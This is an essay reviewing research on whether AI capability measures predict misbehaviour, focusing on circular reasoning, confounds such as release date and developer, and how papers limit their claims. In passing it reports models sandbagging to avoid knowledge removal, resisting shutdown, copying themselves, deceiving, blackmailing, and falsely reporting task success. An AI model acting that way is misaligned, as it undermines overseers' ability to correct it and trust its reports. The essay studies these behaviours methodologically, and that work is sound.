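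One setting gives the model no goal and tests whether it will answer questions badly on purpose to avoid having knowledge removed. Apollo calls this the only clean measure of propensity, but the model still has to understand that good answers would lead to the removal.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between tasks. Several newer models schemed significantly more than the baseline on some tasks and significantly less on others. Newer models also noticed mistakes in the scenarios that Apollo had to correct, such as a file too small to contain a model. If an older model took a test before a correction and a newer one took it after, their scheming rates aren't strictly comparable.

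Lack of skill can also make a model look more misaligned than it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes tests for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. If further training makes a model forget a fact, its answer will differ from the reference, and the test will count this as misalignment even though the model is no more deceptive than before. The study flags models that lose more than five percentage points of capability. It also compares models trained on different content under similar conditions, so that any loss of capability should affect them about equally. Models trained on content chosen to induce misbehaviour changed more than the others, so forgetting can't fully explain the change.

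Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same problem in *Propensity Inference*. In one of their tests, a model reviews security alerts and should point out that an automated system has made a wrong decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to do so in 99% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never failed. They note that confusion about the task could explain some of the failures. Taken alone, this test would suggest that misbehaviour declines with capability, the opposite of Apollo's finding.

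### Changes in behaviour across 23 models

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore studied what changes a model's behaviour instead of how often it misbehaves. They put 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and independently varied 12 features of each workplace. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system with goals of its own, such as whether it is threatened with replacement or whether a human will check its work. The other six included the date and the number of irrelevant emails.

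The study used more than 600,000 runs to estimate how much each feature multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as equal effects. Each model also had its own baseline in each workplace, so frequent misbehaviour, whether from confusion or inclination, would raise that baseline without necessarily changing the estimated effects. This removes much of the influence of skill, but not all, because a model can't respond to a threat it hasn't understood.

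Järviniemi and colleagues sorted models into four capability groups using METR's time horizons. For models that METR hadn't tested, they chose a group based on release date and the capabilities of the same company's other models. The software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons have little in common with the study's simulated workplaces.

The study found no clear trend in how much strategic features mattered as capability increased. Across all the models, strategic and other features predicted misbehaviour about equally well. There was some evidence that more capable models responded more strongly to a conflict between their goal and their employer's. But the effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models and in one scenario, in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. When there was a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification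 first, which may be sensible but counted as failing to send the email.

Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against circularity in test design. Their early scenarios produced no misbehaviour, so they had to change them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves. Removing the threat will then probably reduce the misbehaviour, even if threats don't affect the model's behaviour, because the researcher selected that version for its high rate of misbehaviour. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

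### Forecasts and the Epoch index

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found a much clearer relationship when it compared 28 models' forecasts with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the index's components as tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent, so the index does not include forecasting.

The models read reports on simulated worlds from a strategy game and forecast quantities such as a nation's treasury. For each quantity they gave five estimates, ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes they expected. Models with a higher index forecast better for the nearest dates, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For the most distant dates, models with a higher index forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42, although the 95% interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02.

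More capable models seem to do worse because they detect accelerating growth and raise their high estimates to match it. If the growth then collapses, those estimates are far too high. Merrill and colleagues tested this with simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until the authorities intervened. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. In real measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, the correlation was −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. More capable models did not do worse on influenza, which rises less steeply.

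Whether these forecasts are worse depends on the scoring rule. The rule that Merrill and colleagues prefer penalises a high estimate above the outcome by a tenth of the gap. If 500 people fall ill and two models' high estimates were 1,000 and 10,000, their penalties are 50 and 950. But if the question is only whether more than 400 people will fall ill, the model that expected more cases may well have given the right answer a higher probability. Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts both ways for the four game quantities most likely to collapse. The correlation with the index was −0.51 when they penalised distance and 0.50 when they used yes-or-no questions.

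The index also tests models under different conditions from some of the experiments. According to *Frontier Lag*, it uses each model's best score across settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort. Merrill and colleagues set most models to reason as little as possible when forecasting epidemics and historical data. When they reran three of the strongest models on some of the measles outbreaks with much more reasoning, the correlations at long range changed by less than 0.03. So the mismatch probably doesn't matter here, but it could in a study where reasoning helps more.

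In November 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim* reported that 24 models' scores on yes-or-no forecasts correlated with the Epoch index at 0.71 to 0.82, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. This agrees with the yes-or-no results of Merrill and colleagues. But the paper uses the correlation to check the benchmark, on the grounds that scores that measure forecasting skill should rise with general capability. Researchers can use the correlation to show that the test measures forecasting skill, or they can assume that it does and use the correlation to show that more capable models forecast better. Doing both would be circular, even though the index contains no forecasts.

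### Trading agents that act alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied whether more capable models make more similar trades. Similar mistakes are dangerous because they don't cancel out. If N agents' errors each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part divided by N shrinks as more agents join the market, but ρσ² remains however many there are.

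Ross and colleagues had seven models each respond to 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that reacted to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. They measured capability with two benchmarks that aren't tests of finance: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers.

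Pairs of models with higher average capability traded more alike. Capability and whether the two models shared a developer together accounted for 58% of the differences between pairs when Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, and 48% when they used Chatbot Arena.

Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test will make the result look more certain than it is. The two capability measures also rank at least one model differently. Of the eight models in Ross and colleagues' list of capability scores, GPT-5.4 nano is seventh on MMLU-Pro and third on Chatbot Arena.

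Weaker models may also just be more erratic. If two models have exactly the same tendencies, but random noise makes up half the variance of what is left of each one's trades, they will correlate at only 0.5. Price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions also varied between scenarios, and good traders might respond to these in similar, sensible ways. Ross and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour may be well reasoned. Similar responses become dangerous when the shared information is wrong. In a simulated market where every agent read the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value when all the traders were language models as when they all traded randomly.

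### Why a separate measure doesn't identify the cause

The time horizons, the Epoch index and MMLU-Pro are all based on tasks separate from the behaviour under study, so correlating the behaviour with any of them isn't circular. But a correlation doesn't show that capability causes the behaviour.

Suppose newer training methods happen to encourage some kind of misbehaviour, so that release date correlates with misbehaviour at 0.6. Release date also correlates with capability at 0.8. Even if capability has no effect on misbehaviour, the two will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. This correlation would probably be statistically significant in a study of 28 models, and measuring capability perfectly wouldn't remove it.

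Release date is hard to rule out as an explanation in these studies. Apollo compared newer models with older ones, and Järviniemi and colleagues used release dates to place some of their models. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the Epoch index rises with release date and with changes in how developers train models after pretraining.

Differences between developers are another possible cause. Järviniemi and colleagues' lowest capability group contains all three of their Llama models, the next contains all three Gemini models, and the top two contain only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Comparing the groups therefore partly means comparing companies, whose models can behave differently. For example, adding irrelevant material increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's.

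Wang and colleagues found large differences between developers after adjusting for exam scores. The developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between exam scores and good behaviour ranged from negative to positive and averaged close to zero.

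Ross and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similarly two models traded. They conclude that using models from more companies wouldn't address the main cause of correlated failures. This is too strong. They used seven models from a list of eight, two from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer, whichever model was left out. That is far too few to show that developers don't matter.

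Models from the same company are often closely related, so a large sample may contain less information than it appears to. Merrill and colleagues' 28 models come from only 16 separate releases and include two names for the same Mistral model and three sizes of GPT-5. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each release, the correlation for distant forecasts strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68. They also picked one model per release at random 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time, so near-duplicates didn't create the pattern.

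They also found it among OpenAI's ten models, at −0.80 for the quantities most likely to collapse. They argue that training after pretraining is roughly constant within one company, so only capability varies. That is doubtful for models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, because OpenAI began training models to reason at length in between. Still, the comparison rules out differences between companies as the explanation.

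To investigate the cause, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.1. They tested models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each in a version that had only been pretrained and a version that had been trained further to act as an assistant. On simulated epidemics that grew and then collapsed, greater size and further training each made long-range forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either did alone. Further training made the error at least ten times as large on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It had no comparable effect when the numbers grew linearly without a crash.

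This is much better evidence about causes, because the company is the same and size and further training vary separately. But it covers only two sizes in one family, and neither size nor further training is the same as capability. For instance, further training might harm forecasts by making a model concentrate its predictions on one scenario, regardless of its capability. The Epoch index could then predict bad forecasts across many companies' models only because the models with the highest scores have had the most further training.

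Researchers have more control when they train the models themselves. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same artificial task and separated consistent errors from erratic ones. On long sequences, increasing model size reduced consistent errors much more than erratic ones. Companies' training methods and release schedules can't explain that difference, but an artificial task may reveal little about deception or blackmail. Researchers could test whether capability itself matters by raising it in several ways, such as adding parameters, improving the data and training for longer, and checking whether the behaviour changes each time.

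## Reporting a pattern without claiming a capability law

Researchers who lack an independent measure of capability, or who can't rule out other causes, often report only what the tested models did. They make no claim about what caused the pattern, so they can't be explaining it circularly. But a description like this is less useful than a stronger claim for making decisions about untested models.

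### One finding written three ways

Suppose researchers give 12 language models the same 200 customer complaints and count how often each model promises a refund that it has no authority to offer. The six models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index do this in 18% of conversations, and the other six in 7%. The researchers could write this up as a description, a prediction or a causal law:

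| Version | Wording | Evidence needed | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | In this test, the six models with higher index scores promised unauthorised refunds in 18% of conversations, and the other six in 7% | Accurate records and results for every model tested | A miscount |
| Prediction | On this test, new models with high index scores will promise more unauthorised refunds than new models with low scores | Correct forecasts for models released later | New high-scoring models promise no more than low-scoring ones |
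| Causal law | Making a model more capable makes it promise more unauthorised refunds | Experiments that raise capability in several ways and hold other influences fixed | Capability rises in such an experiment and promises don't |

The description covers 2,400 conversations that have already taken place. Even saying that one model "promises refunds 18% of the time" claims a little more, because it also covers complaints the model hasn't seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that justify this step. The test cases must be independent of the model, so it can't have trained on them. They must also be independent draws from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. If the 200 complaints meet the first two conditions and the model's true rate is 18%, its measured rate will usually fall within about 5 percentage points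 of that.

More complaints would do little to improve a prediction about new models. With 20,000 complaints, the researchers would know each model's rate very precisely, but they would still have only 12 models, and those aren't a random sample of the models companies will release next year.

The causal law could be false even if the prediction kept coming true. Perhaps the companies with the highest-scoring models also train them hardest to please customers, and this training causes the promises. Hardy and colleagues warn that apparent scaling laws may reflect how researchers measure models and which models and benchmarks they include. In their analysis, the general factor in leaderboard scores rose strongly with model size, while some factors specific to one benchmark hardly rose. A curve for average scores can therefore predict averages well and still mislead people about a particular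 capability.

A law can have a limited scope, and stating that scope makes it possible to find out where the regularity stops. In *Renormalized Cellular Intelligence*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) study simulated groups of simple cells that exchange information. They disclaim any "universal intelligence law" and propose that, within a stated family of tasks and conditions, a measure fixed in advance can predict how much communication will help the cells. The prediction held for the family they tested. A stronger version failed because it didn't specify how the hidden quantities and the cells' observations were distributed.

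Describing a pattern without claiming a law doesn't remove statistical overlap. If the Epoch index included the refund test, the description would still be true, but readers would probably mistake it for a link between two separate things.

### How recent papers limit their claims

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* avoids the term "intelligence" for fear of tautology and restricts its claims to its own test protocol. The researchers gave six versions of the Qwen3 model 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving people. Each prompt ended with a short instruction either to keep pursuing the objective without interruption or to be transparent and accept being overruled. One 30-billion-parameter version proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour in 82% of its answers after the first instruction and 3% after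 the second. The paper uses "shutdown avoidance" as a label for a group of outputs and draws no conclusion about the model's intentions. Because the researchers varied the instruction themselves, they can still say that it caused the difference in these scenarios.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) also proposes dropping "intelligence" as a measure, partly because the word assumes that a real, general capacity causes success on many tasks. It suggests asking instead how generally and reliably a model performs. Researchers can answer that without knowing what causes the success, though someone still has to decide which tasks count.

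*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, which defines capability as a stable pattern of behaviour, groups test questions that share four features: the information provided, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. This grouping proved useful when further training cut a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by nearly half. When the researchers looked at the required form of the answers, they found that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, which could have been mistaken for worse reasoning from the score alone. A mistake in the training code had stopped the model from learning when to end an answer. Correcting it raised the score from 25 to 66 without any change to the training data. The researchers used the pattern to decide where to look, and then established the cause by correcting the code.

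In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) test models inside three business applications: one moves databases between systems, one answers questions from documents, and one automates office support. They list ten capabilities, each a named behaviour observable in at least one of the applications. They call the list "a bookkeeping device" and don't claim that models are organised this way internally.

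They found that rewriting the instructions for sorting users' requests raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third. Their software therefore warns anyone who tries to compare results from different conditions. They also grade the evidence behind each result and rank a system's own report lowest. This matters because some systems reported success in up to 55% of the runs in which they had changed nothing.

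Fear of circularity isn't the only reason for restraint, or even the most common one in these papers. Researchers often can't separate the property they are interested in from something else:

- *ContextAdapt* (2026) labels a comparison of training methods "descriptive only". Both of its models trained with Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles, come from the same developer.
- *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) studies a measure of redundancy inside models. Within one family the measure moved with benchmark scores, but so did the models' size and number of layers, so the paper doesn't call it a predictor of capability.
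- *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) warns readers not to treat its leaderboard plots as a controlled law about size, because training methods and the benchmarks that developers target also changed over time.

Wang and colleagues likewise describe a fixed set of models and infer no hidden safety factor.

### The case for restraint

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers, and saw in the videos that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange,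 as one would expect from an animal that had learned that signing a lot brings food.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They criticize it for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions, using vague theories, and describing models as having beliefs and intentions on too little evidence.

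In one study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The experiment showed only that models can tell evaluation transcripts from ordinary ones. Researchers could test whether a model applies this skill to its own situation by checking whether its behaviour changes when it is being evaluated.

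Summerfield and colleagues also think that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a task no matter what and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. The researchers may report that it resists shutdown, when it may only be wavering between conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. This is a good control because, if the model wavers equally often in both cases, researchers don't need to assume a drive for self-preservation to explain the result. The result would still matter because people need shutdown commands to work every time.

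*Lessons from a Chimp* recommends that researchers test clearer hypotheses as well as use plainer language. It criticises much of the scheming literature as merely descriptive, because that work reports how often models misbehave without comparing a treatment with a control. Finding that models sometimes behave imperfectly isn't very informative, since random mistakes would produce the same result.

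A plain description can still be a discovery. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) presents its result as "a claim about a reaction, not about cognition". It argues that knowing how language models generate text doesn't tell anyone in advance which pattern will appear. This is its reply to critics who might object that any pattern is unsurprising because models only produce plausible text. The reply seems right, so the pattern needs an explanation even if the researchers don't have one.

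Researchers could go further and deny that AI capability is a quantity in its own right. On this view, there are benchmark scores, time horizons, the prices that customers will pay and the relations among all these, but no further quantity that they measure. Someone who wants to know whether AI threatens computer security should look at recorded attacks, the cost of insurance and hacking test results, rather than ask how capable AI is in general. This would eliminate circular explanations, because nobody would use capability to explain anything.

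Complete deflation probably goes too far. If "capability" meant only whatever someone chose to measure, no measure of it could be bad. But typing speed is obviously a bad measure of writing ability, and people can see this without an exact definition of good writing. People can use the everyday idea of capability, vague as it is, to reject some measures and make rough comparisons. This objection doesn't apply to the more modest advice to use a specific measure whenever one answers the question.

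### Objections to stopping at description

Even a careful description may contain some theory, because someone has to decide which models count as stronger. Jo and Wilson, who want evaluators to state their theory of capability, compare language models with programs that detect a rare disease. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but useless. People notice the problem because they know what the program is for. The purpose of a general-purpose language model is much less clear.

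Different measures can also rank the same models differently. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found this with two common ways of scoring weak models on hard problems: the average share of attempts that succeed, and the share of problems that a model solves at least once. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at 100 problems. Model A solves the same four problems every time, while model B solves 20 problems once each. A leads 4% to 2% on the first measure, but B leads 20% to 4% on the second. *Hinted Scaling Laws* concludes that no single ranking exists for a measure of capability to recover.

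Using a developer's product range as the measure of capability can be worse. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out what causes what by running experiments. A "flash" model, normally the faster and cheaper kind, got the causes exactly right in 93% of cases and beat every "pro" model tested. On harder problems it scored 91%, while a pro model from its own family scored 36%. A researcher who assumed that pro models were more capable would report that capability makes models worse at identifying causes.

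The Qwen3 study has a similar weakness. It ranks the 30-billion-parameter "Thinking" version as the most capable and says that, within each type of model trained to follow instructions, more capable models misbehaved less after the restraining instruction. But that comparison uses size as its measure of capability. The model ranked most capable misbehaved in 4.2% of its answers, the same rate as a 4-billion-parameter version trained for ordinary instruction-following. Among the ordinary instruction-following versions, misbehaviour fell from 4.2% to 2.8% as size increased, a difference of about one answer in 76. The paper advises against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

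The best reply is to name the measure. "Models with higher Epoch scores" and "larger models" are both clearer than "more capable models". Readers who distrust one measure can repeat the comparison with another. The description still depends on theory, but naming the measure makes that theory easy to find and criticise.

Kalaitzidis, who also worries about circularity, argues that before crediting a system with a capability, researchers should say what mechanism the capability requires and check that a system without it would fail the test. For instance, counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a task doesn't show whether it learned from live feedback or in some other way. Kalaitzidis's requirement is reasonable for anyone who claims that a particular mechanism exists, but someone who reports only the number of attempts doesn't need to meet it.

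A more practical objection is that people have to make decisions about models and tasks that nobody has tested. A shop considering a new model for its complaints department can't do much with a finding that covers only 12 older ones. The problem is harder for regulators, because some of the tasks that worry them most are too dangerous to test.

A true description can even mislead in such cases. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks while varying the models' computing budget for answering. Newer models solved harder tasks when they had a large budget, so tests with a small fixed budget can increasingly underestimate them. "The model failed the hacking test" may be accurate for the budget the evaluators used but falsely reassure readers about an attacker who uses 20 times as much computation.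 McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets. This produces a much better description, but it still doesn't cover budgets larger than those tested.

Defenders of restraint can accept claims that go beyond the data as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. Researchers state the inference they want to make, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against those assumptions, and then narrow the inference to fit the evidence. One of their examples is a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did badly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would have to rule out other explanations,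 including too little data and missing information about the families. Inferring from today's failures that AI can't do some task requires the same kind of assumptions.

Summerfield and colleagues disagree with people who would lower the standard of evidence because AI could be catastrophic, arguing that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how scientists assess the evidence for it. They are right about the evidence, but decisions also depend on what is at stake. A 5% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may be a good reason to delay its release, but not to announce that the model can do this. Researchers can keep their claims modest while the people who use those claims act cautiously. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that publishing rougher findings early is sometimes worthwhile because AI is improving so quickly.

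The remaining objection is that people may come to treat a described pattern as a law. If the refund pattern holds for the next 20 models, companies will plan around it, whatever disclaimer the researchers attached. The pattern would then be good enough for prediction, and the disclaimer would be out of date on that point. But whether people also need a causal law depends on what they want to do. A shop choosing between two existing models can rely on the prediction. A developer that makes its model less capable to reduce unauthorised promises is assuming that capability causes them, and may end up with a weaker model that promises just as many refunds.

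Successful predictions also need to cover enough models. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) asks whether public benchmark scores can predict how language models improve over repeated rounds of a physical task. For each of the 15 pairs among six systems, the researchers used the other four systems to predict which of the two would reach a milestone first, and they were right every time. But because all 15 predictions concern the same six systems, they are much weaker evidence than 15 predictions about 15 new pairs.

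### What to report instead

The researchers who made the refund finding can meet most of these objections without much extra work. They should name the index, its version and the date, and write "models with higher scores on this index" instead of "more capable models". They should also list the index's tests and point out any that share questions or skills with the refund test.

If the index includes the outcome, researchers should recalculate it without that test. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which uses models' strengths to rate benchmarks, does this to prevent "self-referential bias". When rating a benchmark, it calculates each model's strength from the other benchmarks only. Strength is the share of comparisons with other models that the model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A model with 29 wins, two ties and nine losses on the other benchmarks would score 30 out of 40, or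 75%, regardless of its result on the benchmark being rated.

Then the researchers should write down a prediction and test it on models released later, much as Meehl proposed testing a reinforcer on new responses. This is especially important if they found the pattern by checking many possibilities. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, for example, only one of 40 measures of behaviour clearly separated the stronger models from the weaker ones in a group of six. The two stronger models ran about ten controlled experiments per problem, and the other four ran at most one. A measure unrelated to success would still have a 1 in 15 chance of putting the best two of six models on top, so finding one among 40 isn't remarkable. The result is more convincing because the gap is large and controlled experiments are a sensible way to discover causes. Still, counting these experiments in the next six models would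 be a much better test than analysing the first six again.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* shows how later models can test a pattern found in earlier ones. Its method predicted the abilities of 16 newer models fairly well from older ones, but it had badly underestimated the first reasoning models. If the refund prediction failed in the same way, the original description would still be true of the 12 models, and the researchers would have a good idea which training change to investigate next.
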